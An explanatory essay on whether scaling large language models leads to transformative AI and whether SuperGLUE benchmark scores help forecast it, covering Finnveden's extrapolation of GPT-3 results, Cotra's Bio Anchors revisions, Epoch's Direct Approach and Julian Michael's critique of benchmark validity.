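# Do large language models lead to transformative AI, and do benchmarks such as SuperGLUE help to tell?

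## Language models, transformative AI and the SuperGLUE benchmark

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. In December 2020 the researcher Lukas Finnveden published *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a blog post that extrapolated from the test scores of one such model, OpenAI's GPT-3, to much larger successors that nobody had built. He hoped to learn when transformative AI might arrive, which is, roughly, AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of the tests was SuperGLUE, a set of English tasks. Julian Michael, a language-processing researcher who had co-written it, replied that someone might be able to argue for a path from big language models to transformative AI, but that it was very hard to see what SuperGLUE scores had to do with it.

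That reply separates the question of whether making language models bigger and better leads to transformative AI from the question of whether scores on tests like SuperGLUE show how close the field is to it. Language models could lead to transformative AI even if SuperGLUE is useless for measuring progress towards it, or the scores could accurately track an ability that never becomes transformative. Finnveden also doubted the tests. His best guess was that a scaled-up model able to beat all of them would still be a lot worse than people at many important tasks.

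### How a language model learns, and two ways to test it

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words (an English word averages about 1.4 tokens). Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make that token more probable. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

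The standard measure of how badly a model predicts is its loss. For each token in a body of text, researchers take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. A model that put probability 1 on the right token every time would have a loss of zero. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, was about the size of a model with a loss of 2.2. Since e^2.2 is about 9, such a model is on average as unsure as someone guessing among nine equally likely tokens. No model gets to zero on real text, because people do not write predictably enough.

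Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which for GPT-3 gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23. Earlier in 2020, OpenAI researchers had fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate the loss to model size, amount of data and training compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about the same proportion, provided the model and the data grow in step. This pattern had held across many sizes of model, so people felt justified in extrapolating it.

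But a scaling law predicts a model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token. Predicting whether the model will answer a reading-comprehension question correctly also requires a relation between loss and test scores, and Finnveden's method consisted largely of fitting one.

The test score also depends on how the tester uses the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, distinguishes several ways of getting a trained model to do a particular task, including fine-tuning and few-shot prompting. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands. In few-shot prompting, the tester leaves the parameters unchanged, puts some solved examples into the model's input (for GPT-3 usually between ten and a hundred, as many as would fit),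 adds an unsolved one, and lets the model continue the text.

In 2020 fine-tuning usually gave much better scores than few-shot prompting, but it also lets a model learn quirks of one dataset, for instance that a certain word tends to go with the answer "no". Brown and colleagues warned that a fine-tuned model with a nominally human-level score may be much weaker at the underlying task than the score suggests. A few dozen examples in a prompt give a model much less opportunity to learn such quirks, which is why Finnveden was more interested in GPT-3's middling few-shot scores than in the far higher scores of fine-tuned models.

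### What counts as transformative

Michael admitted during the exchange to not really knowing what "transformative AI" meant. This was reasonable, since at least four definitions are in use and they refer to different events.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is the most familiar and the loosest. By the economist Brad DeLong's estimates, the world economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, growing more than it did in the eight decades from 1760 to 1840. It is hard to say whether those 25 years were as profound a change as the Industrial Revolution and, if they were, how much any one technology contributed, so a forecast in these terms is hard to score even after the fact.

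Finnveden relied on a draft report on AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra defined transformative AI in a more measurable way, as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Growth would rise from about 3% a year to 30%, and the economy would double in under three years instead of 23. This definition excludes slow transformations. If the economy grew at 1% a year for 150 years, AI systems could end up running nearly everything without ever meeting the definition.

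A third definition, which Finnveden suggested as a good candidate in the exchange with Michael, is AI that can do the vast majority of economically important tasks more cheaply than a person. Small changes in wording have had large effects on forecasts of this kind. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for a 2017 paper, and the median answer to when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was around 2061. Respondents who were instead asked when all occupations would be fully automatable gave a median answer of around 2138. It is difficult to see how the first could happen almost eighty years before the second.

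The fourth comes from Holden Karnofsky, also of Open Philanthropy, and concerns only science. Its test is whether AI systems can take over essentially all the human activities involved in speeding up scientific and technological progress.

Suppose a company builds a system that does every part of research, from choosing the questions and designing the experiments to directing the laboratory robots and writing up the results. The system would meet Karnofsky's definition as soon as it worked, but it would fail the third definition because it could not do the jobs of nurses, builders, cooks and lorry drivers. Growth might not speed up for years either, if new drugs still needed trials and new factories still needed permits. Karnofsky thinks dramatically faster progress would follow, because automated researchers could improve the technology they run on. He may be right, but that is a further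 prediction, and someone could expect the research system without expecting the growth.

The choice of definition also affects which evidence is relevant. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* examines whether a scaled-up GPT-3 would be generally more intelligent than people across a vast range of domains, and whether it could do economically useful tasks. The first question matters most to those who expect a single general model to be transformative, and the second to those who expect tasks to be automated one at a time. A language test might be decent evidence on the second question but nearly worthless on the first.

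### What SuperGLUE tests

SuperGLUE was created because its predecessor, GLUE, had little left to measure. GLUE appeared in 2018 and combined nine English tasks on single sentences or pairs of sentences into one score. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that the best score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 about a year later, on 24 May 2019. People hired to do the same tasks scored 87.1. By early July the best system had reached 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019).

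Nangia and Bowman also found that models with high GLUE scores depended on large training sets. They mainly tested BERT, which is related to GPT-3 but learns to fill in blanked-out words from the text on both sides rather than to predict the next token. BERT scored 80.5 when fine-tuned on GLUE's full training sets, the largest of which had 393,000 examples, but 68.5 with at most 500 examples per task. The human workers had trained on only 20. Nangia and Bowman concluded that future tests should make systems learn from fewer examples. SuperGLUE, which they also worked on, partly does this. Three of its eight tasks have fewer than 600 training examples, and only one has more than 10,000.

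Wang and colleagues put out a public call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They wanted tasks that current systems could not solve but most college-educated English speakers could, which ruled out anything needing specialist knowledge, such as medical notes. A computer had to be able to mark the answers reliably, which excluded some tasks in which the system writes text. Inputs and outputs had to be fairly simple, so that researchers would not need to build a special model for each task. The team then tested BERT and a group of people on the remaining tasks and dropped those that were too hard for untrained people or too easy for BERT.

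The gap between people and machines at launch was partly a product of selection, because the designers kept tasks that people did well and machines in 2019 did badly. A large gap on such tasks is much better evidence of BERT's weak points than of how far machines in general were from people. The rules about format and marking also excluded most of what people do with language at work, such as holding a conversation or writing a report.

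These are the eight tasks:

- **BoolQ** (Boolean Questions): answer a yes-or-no question that somebody typed into Google, using a passage from Wikipedia.
- **CB** (CommitmentBank): decide whether a short text supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open.
- **COPA** (Choice of Plausible Alternatives): choose the likelier of two causes or effects of an event.
- **MultiRC** (Multi-Sentence Reading Comprehension): read a paragraph and a question, then mark each answer on a list true or false. Several may be true.
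- **ReCoRD** (Reading Comprehension with Commonsense Reasoning Dataset): read a news article and fill in a name missing from a sentence about it.
- **RTE** (Recognizing Textual Entailment): decide whether one sentence follows from another text.
- **WiC** (Word-in-Context): decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.
- **WSC** (Winograd Schema Challenge): decide whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun, in sentences where grammar alone does not settle it.

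In one COPA question, the system is given the premise "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and must say whether this happened because the sun was rising or because somebody had cut the grass. In a WiC question, it must say whether "board" means the same thing in "room and board" as in a sentence about a man nailing boards across windows, which it does not. Most adults would find either question trivial, as the designers intended.

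The overall score is the plain average of the eight task scores. Where a task has two measures, such as the share of individual answers marked correctly and the share of questions with every answer right, these are first combined into one score. Wang and colleagues say that they had no fair basis for weighting the tasks differently. As a result, WSC, with 146 test questions, counts for as much as ReCoRD, with about 10,000, and one more correct answer on WSC raises the overall score by nearly 0.09 points. The scale effectively starts at 47.1, the score of a program that always gives the most frequent answer.

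### The scores from 2019 to 2021

SuperGLUE went online in May 2019, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). People scored 89.8 and BERT scored 69.0. BERT++, a version with extra training on related datasets, scored 71.5, 18 points below people. Wang and colleagues believed the gaps on the individual tasks would be hard to close and expected real progress to need substantive innovations in machine learning.

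Most of the gap closed quickly. *Deep Transfer Learning & Beyond* (2021) reports that less than three months later Facebook's RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a better training procedure, reached 84.6. In October 2019 Google's T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 88.9, which *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes as nearly matching human performance. Retraining T5 later added a few tenths of a point. All of these systems were fine-tuned.

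GPT-3 scored 71.8 in May 2020. This was 17 points below the best score on the leaderboard, but GPT-3 was given only 32 solved examples of each task, or 256 in all, and its parameters were not changed. BERT++ got the same result after training on about 630,000 labelled examples. In a separate comparison on SuperGLUE's development questions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 outscored ordinary fine-tuned BERT with fewer than eight examples per task, and that the score rose steadily with the size of the model.

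Microsoft's DeBERTa, another fill-in-the-blank model, was the first system to outscore people on SuperGLUE. *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020) dates this to 29 December 2020, the same month as the exchange between Finnveden and Michael, when a single model scored 89.9. Other accounts often place it in early 2021. By 6 January 2021, a combination of several DeBERTa models had scored 90.3, and an entry built on T5 had also outscored people, with 90.2.

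The table gives the score for each task, averaging the two measures where a task has two. The DeBERTa column is for the single model.

| Task | People | BERT++ (2019) | GPT-3, few-shot (May 2020) | DeBERTa (Dec 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 79.0 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| CB | 97.4 | 87.6 | 63.8 | 96.1 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 73.8 | 92.0 | 96.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.9 | 47.1 | 53.0 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 71.7 | 90.7 | 94.3 |
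| RTE | 93.6 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 93.2 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 69.5 | 49.4 | 76.4 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 64.3 | 80.1 | 95.9 |
| **Average** | **89.8** | **71.5** | **71.8** | **89.9** |

BERT++ and GPT-3 have almost the same average score on SuperGLUE but very different results on individual tasks. GPT-3 was close to the best systems of its day on COPA, but it did no better than chance on WiC, which includes easy questions such as whether "board" has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings of the WiC task without success, and suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two sentences.

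DeBERTa beat the human average on SuperGLUE, but people were still ahead on five of the eight tasks. It won on average because of a nine-point lead on MultiRC and smaller leads on ReCoRD and BoolQ. Its overall margin was about what one more correct answer on WSC would add. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* noted at the time that a model can pass the human average without passing people on every task.

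Whether people or the combined DeBERTa system ranked first on SuperGLUE depended more on which datasets were averaged than on the type of average. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculated the leaderboard with geometric means, which penalise a poor result on any one task more heavily, and put people back in first place, with DeBERTa at 98.7% of their level. However, that calculation included two diagnostic datasets that SuperGLUE leaves out of its score, and DeBERTa was well behind people on both. On the eight scored tasks alone, the geometric mean still puts DeBERTa ahead by about 1%.

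Model size alone does not explain DeBERTa's record score either. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh of T5's and less than a hundredth of GPT-3's. He and colleagues attributed part of the gain to enlarging their model, but they had also changed how it handles word order and added a new fine-tuning technique. A forecaster who plotted the leaderboard's top scores against model size would have seen a much smaller model set the record. Finnveden avoided this problem by using only GPT-3 and its smaller versions, which OpenAI had trained and tested in the same way.

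Later work made it clearer how much the testing method matters. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested DeBERTa on SuperGLUE with few-shot prompting, which the model wasn't designed for, and reported an average score of 68.4. The same model scores more than 20 points higher when fine-tuned. This difference comes entirely from how the testers used the model, and it is larger than the original gap between BERT++ and people.

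Pengcheng He and colleagues called their result "an important milestone toward general AI", but said in the same paragraph that DeBERTa had not reached human-level understanding of language, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration and DeBERTa could not. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* suggested that SuperGLUE might soon need harder questions or a replacement. Academic researchers kept using it to compare models until at least 2024. There is no clear sign that the leading developers reported SuperGLUE scores for the models they released in 2025 and 2026. They would have had little to gain by doing so, since the top scores were already above the human baseline in January 2021.

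## The case that benchmark trends help to date transformative AI

Finnveden sorted GPT-3's results into 11 categories of task, including translation, factual questions, arithmetic and unscrambling words, and gave each category equal weight. SuperGLUE's eight tasks formed one category, so they made up only an eleventh of his average. He argued that this average rises steadily as a language model gets better at predicting text, and that prediction improves at a known rate as developers spend more computation on training. Anyone who accepts both claims can estimate how much computation, and so how much money, it would take to get a model near the top of all the tests. Linking such scores to transformative AI requires a further argument, and Finnveden considered two.

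### From test scores to a curve

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* uses the few-shot scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions, the smallest of which had 125 million parameters. As they stand, scores on different tasks are not comparable, because guessing gets half the answers right on a yes-or-no task and almost none on a task where the model must supply a missing word. Finnveden therefore rescaled each score to run from 0 at chance to 1 at the best achievable result:

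rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (maximum − chance)

Suppose a model gets 77% on a task with two possible answers, and the assumed maximum is 95%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the rescaled score is (77 − 50) / (95 − 50) = 27/45 = 0.6. The maximum is a rough guess. Where Finnveden had a human score, he assumed the maximum was about five points above it, and for translation he picked a number somewhat arbitrarily. With a maximum of 90%, the same model would score 0.68.

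Averaging by category also removed most of the acceleration that OpenAI's graph seemed to show in GPT-3's performance at the largest model sizes. That graph averaged over individual tests, ten of which were arithmetic, where the models improved suddenly near the top of the size range. Averaging by category counted arithmetic as only one of 11 categories.

Finnveden didn't take the obvious next step of plotting the scores against model size, because OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens. A developer trying to get the best result from a fixed amount of computation would train a small model on far less text. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, so a line through the eight points would be too flat. It would understate how much a larger model gains when its developer divides the computation sensibly between size and data.

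Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against loss because loss reflects both a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. This works only if models that predict text equally well also score equally well on the benchmarks, whether their loss is due to size or to the amount of training text. Finnveden called this the crucial assumption of his procedure and was happy to accept it. It could not have been tested on the eight models, since they differed in size but not in the amount of training text. He used the logarithm of the loss because, under the scaling laws, equal steps along that axis correspond to equal multiples of computation.

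On this graph, scores in most categories improved at similar rates and followed roughly straight lines. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling words and ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models. Scores on these three were near zero for all but the largest models.

A straight line cannot go on for ever, because no score exceeds the maximum. Finnveden thought an S-curve more sensible:

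rescaled score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Here x rises as the logarithm of the loss falls, b is the point at which the score reaches 0.5, and a sets how steep the curve is. The curve bends at 0.5, so progress would already be slowing by the model with a score of 0.6. Finnveden suspected that his S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic, since the points still looked straight. But locating the bend in a noisy S-curve requires plenty of data from beyond it, and he had very little, with none from the part of the curve that mattered most to his forecast.

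### From the curve to computation and money

To estimate how much computation a given loss requires, Finnveden needed a scaling law, and OpenAI had published two. The first gives the lowest loss that a developer can reach with a certain amount of computation and unlimited text. The second gives the loss for a certain number of parameters N and tokens D. From about a trillion parameters onwards, the two contradict each other, because reaching a given loss takes more computation under the second law than under the first.

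This is probably because larger models learn more from each token and so need fewer passes through the text, which the formula based on computation reflects. But they still need at least one pass, so Finnveden used the formula based on size and data, and assumed that very large models would go through the text exactly once, at the usual 6 × N × D operations. In this formula, the data has to grow as roughly the 0.74th power of the model's size, so the computation grows as roughly the 1.74th power. With 10,000 times the computation, a model can be about 200 times as large.

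These estimates are imprecise. GPT-3 took about six times as much computation as the formula gives for its loss, and another set of constants from the same OpenAI paper makes the estimates two to five times larger. These errors are small compared with the increase in computation that Finnveden forecast. He thought that near-perfect scores were at least three orders of magnitude of computation away, and more likely than not to arrive after five or six. Five to six orders of magnitude more than GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP is 3 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which would cost roughly $100 billion to $1 trillion at his assumed price of 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Three orders of magnitude would cost about $1 billion.

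For comparison, OpenAI had started with $1 billion and had since received another $1 billion from Microsoft, while Google had about $130 billion in cash. Finnveden expected the actual cost to be lower than the full estimate. He cut it by about a factor of ten for better software, after allowing for possible shortages of data, and expected cheaper hardware to reduce it to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years.

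He also checked whether developers would run out of text. The largest public collection, Common Crawl, held slightly under a trillion words. Google had scanned more than 40 million books, which at 90,000 words each would add nearly four trillion, and emails and video transcripts would add more. He concluded that developers could go at least ten times past Common Crawl if they had enough reason to. Running the finished model might be a bigger problem. At some point on the graph, each word would cost a cent to read or write, about the same as paying someone $10 an hour to write 15 words a minute. At that price, a model that was worse than people at everything would be hard to sell for menial work unless hardware or algorithms improved.

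In 2020 the curves were a forecast of test scores and the cost of reaching them. Finnveden later tested them properly by adding larger models to the graph.

### What near-perfect scores would mean for jobs

The more practical of Finnveden's two arguments concerns specific jobs. He thought a system with near-perfect scores could quite easily be adapted to customer service, telemarketing, routine assistant work such as scheduling and booking, and research assistance such as copy-editing, finding citations and writing simple code. These examples, which come from Cotra's report, all consist of short tasks. Answering a customer's question or finding a citation takes only a few minutes.

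Reading-comprehension and question-answering tests measure the kinds of skills these jobs require. A customer service system, for example, has to interpret ambiguous messages, recall many answers, and detect when a document doesn't contain the answer so that it can call in a person.

Finnveden's case depended on one model doing well across very different tests, because a fine-tuned model can exploit the quirks of a single dataset. If one model could do almost all of these tests after seeing at most 100 examples of each, it could presumably learn many other tasks from 100 examples. Some of those tasks would be worth money, and an employer would have no particular reason to care how the model did them.

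This is a reasonable argument about which tasks become technically possible, although Michael doubted that answering tidy test questions was good evidence of the ability to do jobs that involve accountability and other software. The argument doesn't extend to transformative AI, and Finnveden didn't claim that it did. None of the tests is especially hard for people, so even a perfect score wouldn't be direct evidence of superhuman ability. It would also be little evidence of whether a system can make long-term plans, understand a particular person deeply or come up with new scientific ideas. Finnveden expected near-perfect scores to be more than enough to automate the short tasks, perhaps with years of delay, but probably not enough to automate most economic activity or transform society.

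### Cotra's model and the length of tasks

Finnveden's other argument uses Cotra's draft report, often called Bio Anchors because it uses biological quantities as reference points. The report's central version starts from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does per second. It multiplies this by ten, assuming that artificial networks are less efficient, and converts the result into a number of parameters. A scaling law then gives how many training samples a network of that size needs.

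The cost of each sample depends on the effective horizon length, meaning how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. In simplified form:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × samples × horizon length in tokens

GPT-3's horizon is one token, because the next token shows whether a prediction was good. A person takes about a quarter of a second to read one token. For a task such as learning an unfamiliar skill, it can take an eight-hour working day to find out whether a strategy is any good. In those 28,800 seconds, a person could read about 115,000 tokens, so training a network of the same size on that task would take about 115,000 times as much compute.

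Cotra's model assumes that a network needs about as many parameters to match people on long tasks as on short ones, and that only the training compute differs. If so, language tests are useful even though they contain no long tasks, because they show roughly how large a network must be to match people on one-token tasks, and that size should also be enough for all other tasks. Finnveden's S-curves approached the maximum score at close to the median size in Cotra's model, which he took as some evidence that the median was about right.

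This is not much evidence, because Cotra's 80% range was so wide that many extrapolations would have landed somewhere in the middle of it. The range spanned more than six orders of magnitude, from 3 × 10^11 parameters (roughly the size of GPT-3) to 10^18. Finnveden also listed reasons why the tests might mislead in either direction. They cover a tiny fraction of all short tasks, so people might still be better than models at the rest. But researchers keep replacing solved tests with ones that machines find unusually hard, which could make human-level ability look further away than it is.

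The larger problem is that language tests provide no information about the horizon. The factor of 115,000 for a day-long task is about five orders of magnitude, as large as the whole gap between GPT-3 and near-perfect scores in Finnveden's forecast. Finnveden was not sure that horizon length was a coherent quantity.

### What Cotra has revised

The full report combined six such anchors into one distribution, then forecast how quickly spending, hardware and algorithms would make that much computation affordable. In 2020 it put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 15%. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised this to 35%, and put the chance at 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The median moved ten years closer (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

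The most important change was that Cotra lowered her bar for transformative AI. She had pictured a system able to do nearly everything that remote workers do, scientific research in particular. By 2022 she thought that automating most of the work in AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could then develop an AI scientist. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, and these systems made AI research ten times faster, it would take one year.

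The lower bar also shortened the training horizon Cotra expected. She had assumed that a transformative model must learn new skills efficiently, and that training this ability would involve horizons of several hours or more. She had seen little sign of such training becoming cheaper, but she concluded that the first transformative models might not need the ability, because programming provides huge amounts of data and quick feedback. She also gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would suffice with comparatively little reinforcement learning. This brought her model much closer to Finnveden's, since he had estimated the cost of a scaled-up language model.

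*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* also corrects the price of computation: a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as the report assumed. Finnveden had already doubled the report's figure for computation per dollar, so the correction reduces his estimate of $100 billion to $1 trillion by about three quarters.

Benchmarks contributed modestly to the revision. Scores on several had risen faster than forecasters predicted, and Cotra counted this as some reason to expect transformative AI sooner, though she was unsure how strong a reason. She counted the slow commercial use of language models as a reason to expect it later, since either the models were less impressive than they seemed or turning a capable model into economic impact was harder than she had thought.

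DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that training data should grow in direct proportion to a model's size, rather than as its 0.8th power, as Cotra had assumed. This makes Cotra's forecast later, because a model whose size is fixed in advance by comparison with the brain now needs more data and computation. Finnveden fixed the loss instead, and since the new recipe reaches any given loss with less computation, that forecast becomes earlier.

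Cotra's biggest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her figures implied that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the predicted rate gives a factor of about 600 and the actual rate about 140,000. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and their efficiency tripled instead. Her main source on algorithms was a study of image classifiers, and she had said that this was the part of the model she had researched least. When John Crox put the measured rates into a successor of her model, it gave a date of 2030.

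Astral Codex Ten counts this in favour of the method, because correcting one or two inputs produces a date that many forecasters now find plausible. That's a fair point, but those forecasters may be wrong, and the horizon lengths in the model were also guesses.

Cotra's views have kept changing. In an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she expected AI that beats the best human experts at anything they can do remotely "probably in the early 2030s". In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year AI agents would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By February a model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) raises the forecast to over 100 hours.

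In November, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) discussed a finding by METR, the evaluation organisation where she now works, that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. METR's published measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Cotra wrote that, taken naively, the finding pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

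### Epoch's Direct Approach

Finnveden converted loss into test scores and then had to argue about what the scores meant. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, did not use test scores. Their method, which their research group Epoch calls the Direct Approach, estimates how much text a model can write before an expert can tell that no person wrote it. They argued that a model must be at least as competent as a person if nobody can tell their work apart.

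They begin with the Chinchilla formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are constants fitted to experiments, and E is the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor. The excess, L − E, also measures how much evidence each token gives a perfect judge about whether a person or the model wrote it. A judge who starts undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs odds of nine to one, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. The number of tokens needed is therefore roughly:

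tokens ≈ slowdown × 2.2 / (L − E)

The slowdown accounts for human judges missing most of the clues. If the excess loss is 0.01, a perfect judge needs about 220 tokens, and a person who is 50 times slower needs about 11,000, roughly the length of a long article. More training computation lowers the excess loss, so longer text can pass. Someone who knows how long a convincing piece of work has to be for a particular job can then work out how much training computation is needed.

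The answer is an upper bound because a system may do a job well without resembling a person. A very strong Go program, for example, can play moves that no human would. Barnett and Besiroglu also saw an advantage over Cotra's model, which forecast only human-level AI and so could not be checked before then. Their method could be tested on chess or Go, where researchers already know how much computation it took to match people.

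But they had not yet tried it, and the estimates for transformative AI rest on two numbers that Epoch's staff estimated. The middle 70% of the staff's combined distribution ran from about 10 to 290 for the slowdown and from about 3,000 to 142,000 tokens for the length of text. The first results gave some probability to transformative AI needing less computation than developers had already used, so the team had to adjust them.

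The Direct Approach avoids having to decide whether SuperGLUE or any other test matters, but its results depend on whose text the model imitates. A model that perfectly imitated web pages would show the competence of the people who write them. Much of what a laboratory scientist or a manager does is never written down, so low loss on public text can't show whether a model can do it. Barnett and Besiroglu suggested that future work study how loss relates to benchmark results, which was Finnveden's starting point.

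### The assumptions that carry the argument

The best-supported assumption in all these forecasts is that loss keeps falling with computation roughly as it did in smaller models. Finnveden also assumed that test scores keep following the loss, which was plausible for a broad average. Individual abilities are less predictable, and arithmetic scores, for example, stayed flat and then jumped. He recognised that if the tasks that transform society are similarly narrow, scaling might produce surprises even while the average improves smoothly.

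The step from short tasks to long ones is much weaker. It assumes that a model large enough to match people at one-token tasks is also large enough for research projects, and that somebody can afford to train it for them. Some recent forecasters partly avoid this problem by using tests that contain long tasks. The original AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), used METR's time horizons (the length of task that an AI completes half the time) to set how much effective computation an automated programmer would need. The time-horizon trend is far closer to the work in question than SuperGLUE is, although it covers only software, not the whole economy.

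Turning an amount of computation into a date also requires forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms, which test scores don't provide. AI itself can change these trends. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and a straight-line extrapolation of the recent rate of progress gives about the same date.

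## The case that SuperGLUE scores say little about the path

Finnveden's forecast is useful only if test scores are informative about work outside the tests. Michael doubted that they are very informative, and explained why in a long exchange of comments under *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. He wrote as julianjm and introduced himself only as a language-processing researcher who was probably sceptical about scaling by the forum's standards. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) confirms his identity by listing julianjm as the University of Washington address of its co-author Julian Michael, who is also an author of SuperGLUE.

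So one of the people who built the test was arguing against forecasting with it, which is a little at odds with how the team had presented it. In 2019 Wang and colleagues called SuperGLUE a "hard-to-game measure of progress" towards general-purpose language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) points out that such language presents success on these particular tasks as progress towards solving language understanding as a whole, and that the field came to treat the benchmark as a general marker of progress. Michael made a more modest claim in the exchange. He thought a benchmark lets researchers compare current systems, and that once those systems reach top scores, their remaining failures suggest what the next benchmark should test.

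### Matching people and being equivalent to them

Michael thought his most important point might be that matching the human score on SuperGLUE is much easier than being equivalent to a person. Many questions about language have no single right answer. People who label sentences in isolation, with no practical purpose to guide them, disagree about what a sentence means or how to apply the instructions, but the answer key records only one answer.

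In a hypothetical test of 100 yes-or-no questions, 80 are clear and 20 are so ambiguous that the answer key might as well be random. A careful person, a reader with perfect judgement, and a system that can handle only the clear questions and guesses at the rest would each get the 80 clear questions right and about 10 of the others. All three would score about 90, so their scores don't distinguish them, and 90 is the test's noise ceiling.

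Some of SuperGLUE's human scores are low enough to make this a serious worry. People scored 80 on WiC, the score they would get if they knew 60% of the answers and tossed a coin for the rest (60 + 40/2 = 80). On MultiRC, Wang and colleagues report that people got every answer to a question right only 51.9% of the time. Someone who cared about the results would not give these tasks even to a person under those conditions. Michael concluded that matching such scores mostly shows that the people were unreliable.

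The argument doesn't work equally well for all eight tasks. People scored 100 on COPA and WSC, so ambiguity cannot have held them back there. On MultiRC, DeBERTa beat the human score by nine points, so that score can't have been the ceiling. DeBERTa may have done so without being the better reader, either because fine-tuning taught it the habits of whoever wrote the answer key, which a newcomer has to guess, or because the people were careless.

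Michael suggested harder tests of equivalence. Researchers can change a question slightly and check whether the model's answer changes when it should, or search for questions on which people agree and the model is wrong. Models did much worse on many tasks under such tests. ANLI, on which GPT-3 improved only modestly, came from a search of the second kind, which targeted other models. Michael suspected that even this improvement might vanish if people searched for GPT-3's own mistakes, trained it on them and searched again.

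Finnveden agreed that this would be a much harder test, but he didn't think it was the relevant one. He argued that people and neural networks are built so differently that each is bound to be worse at something. By the time machines beat people at everything, including surviving on the savannah in a band of hunter-gatherers, they will already be vastly better at most things. In chess, for example, computers beat the best players in the 1990s, but Finnveden thought in 2020 that a person working with a chess program could still do better than the program alone. Anyone who waited for computers to win in every situation would have dated the computers' victory at least 20 years too late.

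Finnveden is right that full equivalence is too high a bar for a forecast of when AI starts to matter, but the SuperGLUE average doesn't work as a lower bar. A score of 90 could still come well before a machine is better than people at most things, and the noise makes it hard to tell how long before. This noise is a problem for SuperGLUE and similar tests because some of their answers are ambiguous, which isn't true of a test of multiplication, for example.

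### How far the tasks are from useful work

Finnveden suspected that benchmarks make models look worse than they are. Researchers select hard and ambiguous questions, so he guessed that a score of 90% on most benchmarks would correspond to at least 99% in ordinary interactions. He asked whether others shared this intuition.

In Michael's experience, researchers adopt a benchmark because it is easy to use and because modest advances will raise the score. Nobody bothers with one that is too hard, and one that is too easy is soon out of date. He also gave an example of high scores that meant little. Models did very well on MultiNLI, a large dataset in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, but he said anyone who played with one of these models for five minutes would find it broken and inconsistent, even on questions that looked easy.

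He went on to say that pretty much every language benchmark had at least one of the faults below.

| Fault | Where Michael saw it |
|---|---|
| The questions are probably easier than those in real use | Most question-answering and reading-comprehension datasets |
| The instructions are too vague, or the labels too noisy, for even people to be reliable enough | RTE, WiC, probably MultiRC and BoolQ |
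| People agree on the answers, but the task is too artificial and basic to turn easily into something useful | WSC, CB, COPA, BoolQ |

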